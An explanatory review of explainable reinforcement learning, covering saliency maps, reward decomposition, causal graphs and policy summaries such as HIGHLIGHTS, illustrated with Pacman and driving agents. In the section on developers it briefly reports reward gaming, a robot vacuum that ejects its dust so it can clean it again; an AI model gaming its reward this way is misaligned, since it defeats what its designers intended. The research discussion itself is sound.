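# Explaining reinforcement learning agents: single decisions, overall behaviour and how users model the agent

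## What there is to explain about an agent's behaviour

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to act so as to collect reward. Everything the agent acts on is its environment. Engineers have trained agents this way to play games, drive cars, control robots and plan medical treatment. Most of these agents rely on neural networks, and people can learn almost nothing from reading their parameters. Explainable reinforcement learning is a research field that tries to make the agents' behaviour understandable. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reviewed more than 250 papers and found no consensus on how to classify them. Part of the difficulty is that "explaining the agent" can mean several things.

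### A Pacman agent at a junction

In the video game Pacman, the player moves through a maze, eating pills and dodging ghosts. Eating a power pill turns the ghosts blue for a while, during which Pacman can eat them. For an agent playing the game, a state is the whole situation at one moment, including where Pacman and the ghosts are and which pills remain. In each state the agent takes an action, here a step in some direction, and the environment returns a new state and a reward, which is a number. In *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022) used rewards of 1 for a normal pill, 5 for a power pill, 20 for the first blue ghost (40, 80 and 160 for the next ones) and −10 for dying. The agent's policy is the rule by which it chooses an action in each state.

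Suppose Pacman stands at a junction. To the right are three normal pills, one per step. To the left are an empty cell, a power pill, another empty cell and then a ghost, which will be blue by the time Pacman reaches it. If we ignore everything after the fourth step, turning right yields a total reward of 3 and turning left yields 25, with 5 for the power pill and 20 for the ghost. But agents usually discount later rewards, multiplying them by a discount rate between 0 and 1 for each step of delay. At a rate of 0.9, the right turn is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71 and the left turn 0.9 × 5 + 0.729 × 20 = 19.08, so the agent turns left. These sums are Q-values. The Q-value of an action is the total discounted future reward the agent can expect if it takes that action in a given state and then follows its policy. At a discount rate of 0, which the textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*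 describes as "myopic", only the next step counts, so the agent turns right, where the first cell has a pill.

An action's value depends on the policy the agent follows afterwards. For an agent that avoids ghosts even when they are blue, the left turn is worth only the power pill, 4.5 after discounting. That is still more than 2.71, so this agent turns left too. Someone who sees only the turn cannot tell whether the agent hunts blue ghosts or avoids them.

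### Why a sequence is harder to explain than a classification

Most work on explaining machine learning has dealt with classifiers, programs that label an input such as a photograph or a loan application. Explaining a classification usually concerns that one input. *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning* (2020) points out that explaining an action in a sequence must also cover the action's possible effect on future states. At the junction, the cell to Pacman's left is empty, so nothing in it could explain the turn. Pacman turns mostly because of the prospect of a blue ghost later, although no ghost is blue at that moment.

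Classifiers and agents also differ in aim. A classifier is supposed to give the right answer, whereas an agent maximises a reward signal that stands for its goal, as *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Broad-XAI* (2021) notes. Knowing the rewards is not enough to explain what the agent does. From the Pacman rewards above, anyone would guess that the agent mainly pursues blue ghosts, but Septon and colleagues found that an agent trained on them, with no further weighting, concentrates on normal pills because the maze holds so many. Although they had set the rewards themselves, they had to watch several full games and inspect the Q-values to establish what their agents preferred. A user with no access to the Q-values would find this much harder.

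Actions also depend on one another. In *Strategically Linked Decisions in Long-Term Planning and Reinforcement Learning*, Hüyük and Doshi-Velez (2025) describe an agent in a maze that goes out of its way to fetch a key. The detour looks like a mistake until the agent uses the key to open a door and take a shortcut. If somebody blocks the door, an optimal agent no longer fetches the key. Hüyük and Doshi-Velez measure the link between the two decisions by how much less likely the earlier action becomes when the later one is no longer available.

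They also construct a case in which two agents follow the same policy, taking the same two actions in a row, for different reasons. The first agent accepts a reward of 0.5 instead of 1 because this leads to a state that offers 2.5. For the second agent, the chosen action gives a reward of 1.5 at each step and the alternative gives 1, so each action is the better choice on its own. If the second action is made unavailable, only the first agent changes its first action. Even a complete record of what an agent does in every state would therefore not fully explain why it does it.

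Nobody can read a complete record of what an agent does, because there are too many states. A small Pacman board might have 120 positions for Pacman, four directions to face, 30 pills that may or may not remain, and two ghosts with 12 possible positions each. That gives about 74 trillion states, and a person who inspected one per second would need over two million years. Real applications are harder still, because the user may not even be able to imagine the relevant states. *Summarizing agent strategies* (Amir, Doshi-Velez and Sarne, 2019) gives the example of a self-driving car, which acts on speed, weather, road conditions and much other sensor data. An experienced driver may never have considered many of the resulting situations, such as a tyre exploding on a nearby car.

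### One decision or overall behaviour, before or after the event

A local explanation gives information about why an agent took, or would take, one action in one state, such as why it turned left. A global explanation gives information about how the agent behaves across all the situations it faces, such as whether it hunts ghosts or avoids them. A survey reproduced in *Local Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) asked volunteers a question similar to the global one. It described two simplified Pacman agents, one that wins by eating the ghost and one that wins by eating all the food, and asked which objective a given visualisation explained.

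Amir and colleagues illustrate the difference between local and global explanations with a medical example. A local explanation of a treatment policy might describe why the agent prescribed a particular drug to a particular patient. A global explanation would show various patients, or the course of their illnesses, with the treatment the agent would assign in each case. The reason for one prescription doesn't establish how the agent would treat a patient with different readings, and a doctor who understands the general pattern may still be baffled by a particular case.

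Some behaviour worth explaining doesn't fit well as either a single decision or the whole policy. Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026), in *BXRL*, imagine a music recommender that works well, except that it plays *The Final Countdown* in answer to 10% of queries. No single choice needs explaining, since the song is fine each time, and an account of the whole policy would be mostly about other songs. The operators want to understand a recurring pattern. Rachum and colleagues propose to define any such pattern as a function that assigns each policy a number for how strongly it shows the pattern. Pooling three earlier surveys, and leaving aside work that mainly aims to summarise policies, they counted 192 papers on explaining a policy and 105 on explaining single actions. Only 3 papers were about what the agent's goals are, which is surprising because people naturally ask about them.

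Explanations also differ in timing. Amir, Doshi-Velez and Sarne (2018), in *Agent Strategy Summarization*, observed that existing methods mostly explained a decision after the agent had made it. They wanted methods that would describe what an agent is likely to do "before the agent actually acts", and they discussed this at greater length in 2019. They associate explanation after the event with single decisions, and explanation beforehand with overall behaviour. This is usually the case, but a user can also ask in advance what a robot would do in one particular state, and an engineer can go through a robot's entire log after an accident. Timing matters because it affects what the user can still do with the information. For example, a passenger who learns in advance how a car handles icy roads can decide not to get in.

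### What the user believes and what the designer assumes

Since no explanation covers every state, users have to fill in the rest with a mental model, which is what they believe about how the agent behaves and what it is trying to achieve. The idea predates explainable reinforcement learning. Norman's 1983 chapter *Some Observations on Mental Models* describes people solving arithmetic problems on pocket calculators. They pressed the clear key several times before each problem, even on machines that did not require clearing. Several of them admitted that such habits were superstition, but following one rule for every calculator meant they didn't have to remember how each one worked. Norman concluded that mental models are incomplete and unstable, and that people have great difficulty "running" them to predict what a device will do. A user who has watched six clips of a Pacman agent will probably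 also struggle to predict what it will do.

Norman also insisted on separating a person's mental model from a scientist's conception of it, which is "a model of a model". Research on explaining agents likewise needs to separate the user's mental model from the user model, which is the designer's computational assumption about how a user forms a mental model from what the designer shows. Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization*, treat user models as hypotheses about how people generalise from examples. A program can use one of these hypotheses to simulate what a user would conclude from a set of examples, and then select the examples that lead to the best predictions.

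It is easy to confuse a user's mental model of the agent with the user model, which is a model of the user. Suppose a viewer watches clips in which Pacman heads for a power pill whenever ghosts come near, and concludes that the agent is protecting itself. That belief is the viewer's mental model, and we check it against the agent. The program that picked the clips may have relied on the assumption that viewers would infer a preference for blue ghosts. That assumption is the user model, and we check it against the viewer. Either model can be right while the other is wrong. A user may form an accurate mental model in a way the designer never considered, and a user model may be excellent because it predicts the user's mistakes.

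Two models of how users predict an agent's behaviour dominate the literature. In the inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) model, the user infers from the agent's actions which rewards it is pursuing, then predicts its action in a new situation by working out what would earn those rewards there. In the imitation learning (IL) model, the user remembers what the agent did in the situations shown and expects the same action in similar ones, without considering which rewards it is pursuing.

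The two models can give opposite predictions. Suppose a clip shows Pacman turning left towards a power pill, and the user must then predict its move in a nearly identical maze with the power pill on the right. A user who has inferred that the agent wants power pills will expect a right turn, while one who goes by resemblance may well expect a left turn, depending on which features make two mazes look alike to that person. Lage and colleagues find some support for both models in cognitive science. People infer others' beliefs and desires from their actions, at least sometimes. The support for IL is less direct. It includes evidence that people planning their own actions sometimes rely on past experience of a situation, and Lage and colleagues suggest only that people may do something similar when they predict someone else's actions.

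### Who needs to understand what

A developer usually starts with a fault in the agent's behaviour. Rachum and colleagues mention robotaxis that brake unnecessarily hard near cyclists, and warehouse robots that "play chicken", speeding towards each other and swerving at the last moment. The developer wants to know whether the agent lacked information, met situations unlike those in training, or did just what its rewards encouraged. In *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, Gajcin and Dusparic (2022) cite an example of the last case, a robot vacuum cleaner that ejects the dust it has collected so that it can clean it up again. Reasons for single actions are valuable to the developer, who can change the reward.

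A clinician judging a treatment policy has a different problem, because most of the patients who matter are ones the agent has not yet seen. The agent may combine a patient's readings and history in ways too complex to follow on the spot, so Amir and colleagues argue that the clinician should ideally learn in advance how and when to use it. Following only some of the agent's advice can also be worse than following none. In Hüyük and Doshi-Velez's two-step example, a person who ignores both recommendations gets a reward of 2, but one who follows only the first gets 1.5. When treatments depend on each other like this, a clinician needs to know which recommendations to follow together.

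Nashed and Goldman (2022), in *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, consider a self-driving car that stops behind a truck for a long time. A passenger may want a reason for the wait, but will also want to know what the car will do next and whether it can cope if a child runs into the road. Passengers cannot repair the car, and most cannot interpret its Q-values. Yet according to Gajcin and Dusparic, most explanation methods address developers and experts, often in low-level technical terms that other users may not understand.

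Researchers hold four views about how to provide this understanding. The first is to explain single decisions, for instance with saliency maps, which mark the parts of the input that most affected a choice, or with reward decomposition, which splits a Q-value by kind of reward. The second is to provide policy summaries, which are small sets of demonstrations or descriptive texts prepared without a model of the user. The third is to design those summaries around how users infer a policy from examples, and the fourth is to adapt the explanation to each user through tests and questions. Researchers disagree about whether users learn more from well-chosen situations or from reasons for single actions, how people infer a policy from examples, whether matching their reasoning helps, and which measures show that a user understands an agent.

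## The case for explaining single decisions

People who ask for an explanation usually want to understand a particular event. A description of the car's general driving style would hardly answer the passenger stuck behind a truck. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017) reviews research in philosophy, psychology and cognitive science on how people explain things to each other. Miller concentrates on "everyday" explanations of particular facts, arguing that users lose trust because they can't make sense of behaviour they have observed, rather than because they lack a general theory.

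Miller's main finding is that why-questions are contrastive. Someone who asks why P happened wants to know why P happened rather than Q. P is the fact and Q, which people often leave unsaid, is the foil. If somebody asks why Elizabeth opened the door, "Because she was hot" is a good answer when the foil is leaving the door closed, but a poor one when the foil is turning on the air conditioning, because being hot would explain either action. According to *Explainable AI* (2017), most researchers in these fields hold that every why-question has a foil, although Miller cites two philosophers who think that questions asked out of plain curiosity have none.

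Foils make explaining easier, because the explainer only has to cover the differences between the two cases. A viewer who expected Pacman to turn right at the junction only needs to hear what the left turn offers that the right turn doesn't. Miller adds that people want one or two causes instead of a complete list, and that causes satisfy them better than probabilities. This counts against some existing methods, such as one Saulières describes that justifies an action by its probability of success.

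Demonstrations, however, may not reveal the causes of an agent's behaviour. In *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017) trained agents to imitate an expert player of Atari games. For some agents, a few pixels at the top of the screen encoded the expert's most likely next move, while for the others these pixels were random. All the agents scored at or above human level, and the researchers could not tell the two groups apart by watching them play. An agent that relied on the hints would presumably fail without them, but clips recorded with the hints in place would not show this. The researchers saw the difference immediately when they looked at which parts of the screen affected the agents' choices.

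### Saliency maps

Greydanus and colleagues did this with saliency maps. To make one, they blurred a small patch of a game frame, which in the tennis-like game Pong might make the position of the ball uncertain. They passed the blurred frame through the agent's network and compared its scores for the possible actions with those for the original frame. The saliency of the patch is half the sum of the squared differences. They repeated this at every fifth pixel and overlaid the results on the frame in colour. The network also estimates how much reward is still to come, and they made a second map from changes in that estimate.

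The maps changed the researchers' minds about a Pong agent that often won with a "kill shot". After watching it play, they had thought it lured its opponent to the bottom of the screen and then aimed at the top. The maps showed that while it set up the shot, its choices depended on little besides the position of its own paddle, and not on the ball. Greydanus and colleagues concluded that it had learned a precise series of moves that beat this one, fully predictable opponent. In Ms. Pac-Man, several half-trained agents ignored the ghosts, so the researchers checked the rewards and found no penalty for getting caught.

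Blurring or removing part of the input can also change an agent's scores for reasons unrelated to its choice. Puri, Verma and colleagues (2019), in *Explain Your Move*, give the example of a chess position in which White moves a bishop to trap Black's rook and queen. Removing White's queen makes every move worse, so earlier methods highlight it, although it plays no part in the trap. Removing a certain black pawn makes a different move more attractive, so they may highlight the pawn too.

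Their method, SARFA, corrects for both effects. It first turns the Q-values into shares that add up to 1, by raising *e* to the power of each Q-value and dividing by the total. Δp is the amount by which the chosen action's share falls when an object disappears. SARFA then calculates the shares among the other actions alone and measures how much they have changed with the KL divergence D, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. It converts D into K = 1/(1 + D), which is close to 1 when the other actions keep their relative standing. The object's saliency is the harmonic mean of K and Δp, 2KΔp/(K + Δp), which is low if either is low.

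Suppose Pacman's Q-values are 2 for left, 1 for right and 0 for up, so that it goes left. Removing three different objects might have these effects:

| Effect of removing the object | New Q-values (left, right, up) | Δp | K | Saliency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every action loses 1 | 1, 0, −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Left loses 2 | 0, 1, 0 | 0.45 | 1 | 0.62 |
| Up gains 5 | 2, 1, 5 | 0.62 | 0.45 | 0.52 |

The object in the last row has the largest effect on left's share, but only because up has become so attractive. With K in the formula, this object ranks below the one that makes going left worthwhile. Compared with having no map, chess players solved more puzzles with SARFA's maps and fewer with maps from two earlier methods.

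Layer-wise relevance propagation traces a decision back through the network without altering the image. In *Local and global explanations of agent behavior*, Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2021) start from the Q-value of the action they want to explain and work backwards. At each layer, they divide a neuron's relevance among the neurons that feed into it, keeping the total the same. A Q-value of 10 might split into 12 for one neuron and −2 for another, where the negative number means evidence against the action. When they reach the input, every pixel has a share of the original 10. Researchers can choose different rules for dividing the relevance, and Huber and colleagues use one that produces more selective maps. The drawback is that this method requires access to the inside of the network, while perturbation needs only its outputs.

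### Testing what a map suggests

A saliency map may correctly show that part of the screen affected a choice and still mislead people about why. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, collected 46 claims about agents from 11 papers that used saliency maps as evidence. Only three of the claims had further experimental support. Atrey and colleagues then tested three plausible interpretations of saliency maps by changing the game.

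In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out a wall of bricks, and good agents often dig a tunnel through the wall. Saliency maps highlight the tunnel, but the highlighting depends heavily on the tunnel's location. Moving the tunnel left weakened the saliency, and moving it right strengthened it. If the agent had learned to aim at tunnels, as one might conclude from the maps, the bright region should have followed the tunnel in both directions.

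The other two tests used Amidar, a game similar to Pacman. The score display lit up in the saliency maps throughout the game, suggesting that the agent used it as a guide. When Atrey and colleagues tampered with the score, the agent played worse, by very different amounts depending on the change, yet the maps hardly changed. The agent did depend on the display, but the maps didn't show when this mattered. In the other test, the saliency of enemies had no meaningful correlation with their distance from the player over 1,000 frames, although they had seemed to light up more when they were close. Moving the enemies made almost no difference.

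Atrey and colleagues recommend using saliency maps as a source of hypotheses rather than giving up on them. Each hypothesis should state what is salient, what that implies the agent has learned and what behaviour results, so that an experiment can prove it wrong. The conclusion about the Pong agent is a good hypothesis by this standard, and researchers could test it by making the opponent less predictable. The hint pixels are stronger evidence for the method because the researchers had planted the cause themselves. SARFA identifies more accurately which objects matter in one position, but it doesn't establish what the agent has learned about them.

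Developers can run such experiments, but most users can't. Septon and colleagues note that users have also found saliency maps hard to interpret. For example, a bright patch over a ghost shows that the ghost influenced the agent's decision, but not whether the agent is chasing it or running away.

### Reward decomposition

Reward decomposition can tell chasing from fleeing, because it splits each Q-value by kind of reward. Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, write this as

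Q(s,a) = Σ_c Q_c(s,a),

where Q_c(s,a) is the future reward of kind c that the agent can expect from taking action a in state s.

One network can learn all the components. In Septon and colleagues' Pacman agents, the components share early layers that process the image, and each has its own later layers that output its Q-values for all the actions. The agent adds up the components' Q-values for each action and takes the action with the highest total. During training, the game returns a separate reward r_c for each component. Juozapaitis and colleagues move each Q_c towards r_c + γQ_c(s′,a⁺), where γ is the discount rate, s′ is the next state and a⁺ is the action with the highest *total* Q-value in that state.

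Take Pacman at the junction again, with values that now include some risk of dying:

| Component | Left | Right | Left minus right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pills of both kinds | 4.5 | 2.7 | +1.8 |
| Blue ghosts | 14.6 | 0 | +14.6 |
| Dying | −4.0 | −1.0 | −3.0 |
| Total | 15.1 | 1.7 | +13.4 |

The last column is a contrastive explanation, with the left turn as the fact and the right turn as the foil. When there are many components, Juozapaitis and colleagues shorten the explanation by adding up the disadvantages of the chosen action, here 3.0, and finding the smallest set of advantages that outweighs them. Blue ghosts alone are enough, so they can leave out pills and explain that the agent accepts a higher risk of dying to get a blue ghost. An agent that avoids even blue ghosts might also turn left, but the table would distinguish the two agents because the second one's value for blue ghosts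 would be 0.

This works only if the training method produces component values that match what the agent will really do. An earlier method, HRA, trains each component as if the agent would always act to maximise that component. Juozapaitis and colleagues tried it in a small grid world with cliffs, gold bars and treasure. In the cell just below the treasure, the agent kept walking into a wall until the episode ended. The gold component was valued as if the agent would collect the gold later, and the treasure component as if it would still get the treasure, so walking into the wall appeared to lead to both. Stepping up to the treasure would have ended the episode without any gold. The researchers could diagnose this fault only because they could see the separate components, so decomposition can be useful even when the training is bad.

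Their own update rule avoids the problem because all the components assume the same next action. They proved that it converges to the correct component values when the agent stores its values in a table, and a neural network version came very close to the correct values in the grid world. Septon and colleagues, however, used HRA for their Pacman and driving agents. Their bars show the values the agents used to choose actions, but those values may be poor forecasts of the rewards the agents would go on to collect.

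Decomposition also needs components that mean something to the user, which many environments provide. The reward in one version of the strategy game Dota 2 combines more than ten quantities, such as kills, deaths and net worth, and a simulated moon landing has separate rewards for crashing, landing safely and using fuel. But if a chess agent is rewarded only for winning, its reward can't be split. The components must also be present during training, so they can't be added to a finished agent, whereas a saliency map can be drawn for one. Where decomposition is possible, users seem to benefit more from it than from saliency maps, judging by Huber and colleagues' account of *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*.

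### Contrastive and causal explanations

The foil people have in mind is often a whole course of action. In *Contrastive Explanations for Reinforcement Learning in terms of Expected Consequences*, van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues (2018) consider an agent that has to cross a grid while avoiding traps and a monster. A user might ask why it goes up and then right, instead of going right until it hits a wall and then up. Their method creates a second policy by adding a bonus to the Q-values of the actions the user suggested. The bonus shrinks with distance from the current state, so the second policy gradually returns to the agent's usual behaviour. The method then simulates both policies, translates the results into terms such as "next to the monster" or "in the forest", and reports the consequences that occur under only one of them.

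Leaving out the shared consequences may not help. The user study in *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?* (2022) found that complete explanations were never worse than contrastive ones and that people often preferred them, at least when the complete version was reasonably short. This suggests that any advantage of contrastive explanations depends on how long the complete version is. It doesn't refute Miller, whose argument is partly that complete explanations get too long.

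Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens*, answer why-questions with a causal graph. In their demonstration on the strategy game StarCraft II, the nodes are quantities such as the numbers of workers, supply depots and destroyed enemy units, and each arrow is labelled with the action through which one quantity affects another. The researchers draw the arrows by hand, and the program learns the size of each effect from recorded play. To explain an action, the program follows the arrows from that action to the rewards and keeps only the first and last links of the chain.

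If the user asks why the agent built a supply depot instead of barracks, the program compares the current state with one in which building barracks would have been better. In one example, the agent has one depot and, according to the model, would need three before it built barracks. The program therefore answers that the agent built the depot to increase its number of depots, with the ultimate goal of destroying more enemy units and buildings.

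Madumal and colleagues tested this by asking 120 people to predict the agent's next action in eight new clips. A correct prediction earned two points and "I don't know" earned one. People who had seen the causal explanations averaged 10.90 out of 16. Those who had seen only the gameplay averaged 8.53, barely more than the 8 points for answering "I don't know" every time. Participants did only slightly worse on the half of the clips that showed behaviour no earlier explanation had covered, but which they could work out by combining several. So explanations of single actions can help people predict behaviour in new situations, at least when the explanations all come from the same causal graph. The explanations had no significant effect on trust.

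Later researchers have tried to do without the hand-drawn graph. *CausalXRL* (Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller, 2026) uses MicroRTS, a simple war game in which two players gather resources and build units. Experts choose the quantities that matter, such as how many units of each type a side has, and a program records them over many games. For every ordered pair of quantities, the program fits a statistical model of how a change in one would affect the other if the rest stayed constant. It draws an arrow when at least 97.5% of the estimated effects have the same sign, which produces a global graph for all the recorded games. The same models also give a local graph for any state, with the strength of each effect written on its arrow.

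Eight experienced players of strategy games rated both kinds of graph from 1 to 5. The local graphs scored higher than the global graph for helping players understand the agents (4.63 against 4.50), being satisfying (4.50 against 4.00) and containing enough information (4.38 against 3.75). In a prediction task, all eight answers were correct with the local graphs, compared with four out of eight when players could see only earlier states and scores for the importance of each quantity. Zhang and colleagues call this exploratory evidence, and the ratings do not cleanly compare local with global information, because the global graph's arrows did not show strengths.

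The graphs also depend on the chosen threshold. One local graph shows a trade-off between two types of unit, but the arrows between these types disappear from the global graph under a stricter threshold. More importantly, Zhang and colleagues say that their models imitate the agent's behaviour and do not recover its internal reasoning. Two agents that always act alike but for different reasons, like the pair that Hüyük and Doshi-Velez constructed, would get the same graph. Reward decomposition is better suited to telling such agents apart because it draws on the values that the agent itself uses to choose.

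### One state at a time

The reward table for Pacman's left turn describes one junction. A high value for blue ghosts implies that the agent expects to eat one soon, but the table doesn't show what the agent would do with two ghosts nearby, or after the last power pill has gone. Huber and colleagues write that local explanations "do not provide any information about its behavior in different contexts". Users seem to notice this gap. In a pilot survey of 82 people, van der Waa and colleagues found that most favoured explanations of the agent's strategy over explanations of its next action. The researchers add, however, that the best next action in their simple grid was often obvious.

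Explaining decisions in many states requires someone to choose the states. If users choose, Miller's review suggests that they will mostly ask about actions that surprise them, but an agent that plays well by reading hint pixels never does anything surprising. If researchers choose, their selection affects what users come to believe. Septon and colleagues could not show reward bars for every moment of a Pacman game, so they picked either states in which the choice of action mattered most or states that the agent met frequently. Even accurate explanations could make the same agent seem intent on hunting ghosts if they came from junctions next to a power pill, or on collecting pills if they came from quiet corridors.

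## The case for summarising overall behaviour without modelling the user

A person supervising an agent may have no time for explanations of its decisions. Menkes, Hallak and Amir (2025), in *"Trust me on this" Explaining Agent Behavior to a Human Terminator*, consider an operator who watches an agent and can take over for a fixed number of steps, with a penalty for doing so. A driver whose car is about to make a mistake might have a second or two to react. Menkes and colleagues argue that explaining each state in real time and expecting an immediate decision may not be feasible. Learning where the car tends to go wrong before setting off would help the driver more.

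Watching an agent for a while is a poor way to learn how it behaves overall. *HIGHLIGHTS* (Amir and Amir, 2018) points out that much of what an agent does is uninteresting, such as a self-driving car sitting in traffic for an hour. People watching long recordings may also stop paying attention and miss what matters. Sports scouts solve a similar problem by watching highlights of a player's games. Those highlights tend to show only successes, but a policy summary should include failures too.

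Many researchers think they can choose the clips for a summary by looking only at the agent. People will want to see what the agent does in states where a wrong move would greatly reduce its reward, however they reason about it afterwards. Huber and colleagues chose a method of this kind partly because it makes no assumptions about people's reasoning. A designer who makes such assumptions may get them wrong, and a summary that suits people who infer an agent's goals may not suit people who compare new situations with the ones they have seen.

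### How HIGHLIGHTS chooses clips

HIGHLIGHTS is an algorithm that scores each state by its importance,

I(s) = max_a Q(s,a) − min_a Q(s,a),

which is the gap between the agent's Q-values for the best and the worst action in state s. A driver who misses a turn in a city can usually take the next one and arrive at about the same time, so the gap is small. Missing a motorway exit can mean a long detour, so the gap is large. At Pacman's junction, where going left was worth 15.1 and going right 1.7, the importance would be 13.4 if these were the only two moves.

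A single state shows very little about how an agent behaves, so HIGHLIGHTS shows each important state in a clip with the states before and after it. In Amir and Amir's experiments, a clip ran for 40 states, ten of which came after the important one. Viewers also have limited time, so the designer limits the number of clips, in this case to five.

The algorithm picks clips while the agent plays, here over 50 games, until it fills its budget of five. From then on, whenever the agent reaches a state more important than the one the lowest-scoring clip was chosen for, the algorithm replaces that clip with a new one. After adding a clip, it ignores the next 50 states so that clips don't overlap.

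Five clips chosen this way may all show the same kind of situation. Suppose four of them show narrow escapes from ghosts, with importance 90, 85, 80 and 75, and the fifth shows Pacman reaching a power pill, with importance 40. The agent then has another narrow escape, with importance 60. HIGHLIGHTS replaces the power pill clip with the new one, so all five clips now show escapes. A variant called HIGHLIGHTS-DIV compares the new state's importance only with that of the most similar state already in the summary. If that is the escape with importance 75, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV leaves out the new clip and keeps the power pill clip.

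HIGHLIGHTS-DIV needs a measure of similarity between states. Amir and Amir suggest the distance between lists of the states' features, and Huber and colleagues used the distance between the raw pixels of the game frames. Choosing a measure arguably involves an assumption about viewers, because the filter is meant to leave out what people would find repetitive. Two frames can differ in very few pixels and still look quite different to a player, for instance if a ghost has moved one step closer and blocked the only way out.

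### Comparing the best action with the worst or the second-best

In the Pacman game that Amir and Amir used, the agent had at most four moves in any state. They warned that their formula might not make sense with many possible actions, because an agent would never consider the worst one. Huber and colleagues ran into this problem with the Atari version of the game, which has nine actions. Some of these overlap, so that "left" and "up-left", for example, often have the same effect, and two of their three agents were clearly biased against certain actions. An agent learns Q-values by trying things out, so its values for neglected actions can be arbitrarily low. A state may then seem important only because of a meaningless number. Huber and colleagues therefore used the gap between the best and the second-best action:

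I(s) = max_a Q(s,a) − second-highest_a Q(s,a).

Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, had already proposed another formula, which subtracts the average Q-value from the highest. The choice between these formulas can change which states people see:

| Q-values of the four actions | Best minus worst | Best minus second-best | Best minus average |
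|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 9.5, 9, −50 | 60 | 0.5 | 15.4 |
| 10, 2, 1, 0 | 10 | 8 | 6.8 |
| 10, 10, 0, 0 | 10 | 0 | 5 |

If there is room for only one clip, the original formula selects the state in the top row, where three actions are fine and one is disastrous. Huber and colleagues' formula selects the state in the middle row, where only one action is any good. The better choice depends on whether the −50 is an accurate estimate. If the agent has learned from experience that this action leads straight into a ghost, viewers may want to know that the agent avoids it. If the agent has hardly ever tried the action, the clip will show Pacman choosing between three nearly equal moves for no apparent reason.

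The bottom row shows a weakness of the newer formula. When the two best actions are equally good, the gap between them is zero, even if every other action is much worse. Since overlapping actions are common in the Atari game, the formula may miss some decisive moments there.

All three formulas also depend on the values the agent itself assigns to its moves. A badly trained agent that hasn't learned to avoid ghosts may assign similar values to every move as one approaches, so the formulas will not count that moment as important. Amir and Amir acknowledge that poor agents may fail to recognise the states people care about, and suggest combining the importance values of several agents. Until someone does this, the summary may well leave out the dangers the agent has overlooked.

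### Choosing the better of two agents

Amir and Amir tested whether their summaries help people judge how capable an agent is. They trained three Pacman agents for 200, 400 and 2,000 games, which then averaged 2,262, 2,732 and 3,826 points. Forty people watched summaries of two agents side by side, without the score, and picked the one they would like to play for them. Participants earned ten cents each time they picked the better agent. Each person compared every pair of agents three times, once with HIGHLIGHTS, once with random clips and once with the first clips of a recording.

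The odds of a correct choice were 2.38 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS as with random clips, and 12 times as high as with the first clips. An odds ratio of 2.38 would raise a success rate of 60% to 78%. The first clips were especially misleading when people compared the weakest agent with the strongest, apparently because the strongest agent took more risks early on and looked as if it would soon die. So watching an agent until you run out of time can give you the wrong impression.

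The advantage over random clips was significant only when people compared the agents trained for 400 and 2,000 games. Amir and Amir suggest that the two weaker agents were too similar to tell apart with any summary, while the weakest and the strongest differed so much that random clips were enough. A second experiment with 48 people partly contradicts this. The odds of telling the two weaker agents apart were 4.2 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV as with HIGHLIGHTS, though the two methods did not differ significantly for the other pairs. Both methods beat random clips overall. HIGHLIGHTS did worse on the two weaker agents than it had in the first experiment, but the advantage of HIGHLIGHTS-DIV over it remained significant when Amir and Amir pooled the data from both experiments.

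The participants' comments suggest that they often relied on single events. Many who compared the two weaker agents mentioned that a ghost had caught one of them in its HIGHLIGHTS-DIV summary. They were right that this agent was worse, but one capture in five clips doesn't establish how often it gets caught, particularly when an algorithm chose the clips for their high stakes. Similarly, in a pilot study with a driving agent, Menkes and colleagues noticed that people tended to match summaries containing collisions with other scenes of collisions, regardless of speed or lane changes. Amir and Amir think that summaries should also convey how likely each situation is.

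People were also poor judges of how much they had learned. When comparing the agents with 400 and 2,000 games of training, they did better with HIGHLIGHTS than with random clips but felt no more confident. Amir and Amir suspect that viewers think a short summary is sufficient because they don't know what it leaves out.

### Critical states and when to take over

Huang and colleagues wanted summaries to help people decide whether to use a robot and when to take control from it. They call a state critical if the gap between its best and average Q-values exceeds a threshold. Their other definition instead uses the entropy of the policy, which measures how evenly the agent spreads its probability over the possible actions. A state is critical if the entropy is low, meaning that the agent strongly prefers a few actions.

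With ordinary training, an agent may end up always choosing one action, which would make every state critical. Huang and colleagues therefore rewarded their agents for acting as randomly as they could without losing much other reward. Such an agent acts randomly except where the choice matters a lot. In practice, the definition based on Q-values was more reliable, because an agent can learn to seem random without behaving randomly. For example, if the environment caps outputs at a limit, the agent can vary its outputs above that limit and they will all have the same effect.

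Suppose a car's critical states show it stopping at a red light, stopping for a pedestrian on a crossing, and stopping at an empty crossing. One passenger may refuse to get in because stopping at an empty crossing is a mistake. Another may accept the ride but be ready to brake if a pedestrian crosses elsewhere, because none of the states shows that situation. Huang and colleagues reason that users don't care what the agent does in states they consider unimportant. In important states, users can trust the agent if they have seen it handle similar ones correctly, and should take over if it doesn't seem to treat the state as critical.

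They first tested this in Pong with 72 people and hand-made sets of critical states, each with at most one kind of error. People who saw the agent take a wrong action trusted it much less than those who saw a set with no errors. But ratings did not drop significantly when a critical state was missing or when the set included a state that wasn't critical. Nearly half of those who had seen only correct behaviour still wanted to take over from the agent in very similar states. So people noticed visible mistakes, but most inferred less from omissions than they would need to for the argument to hold.

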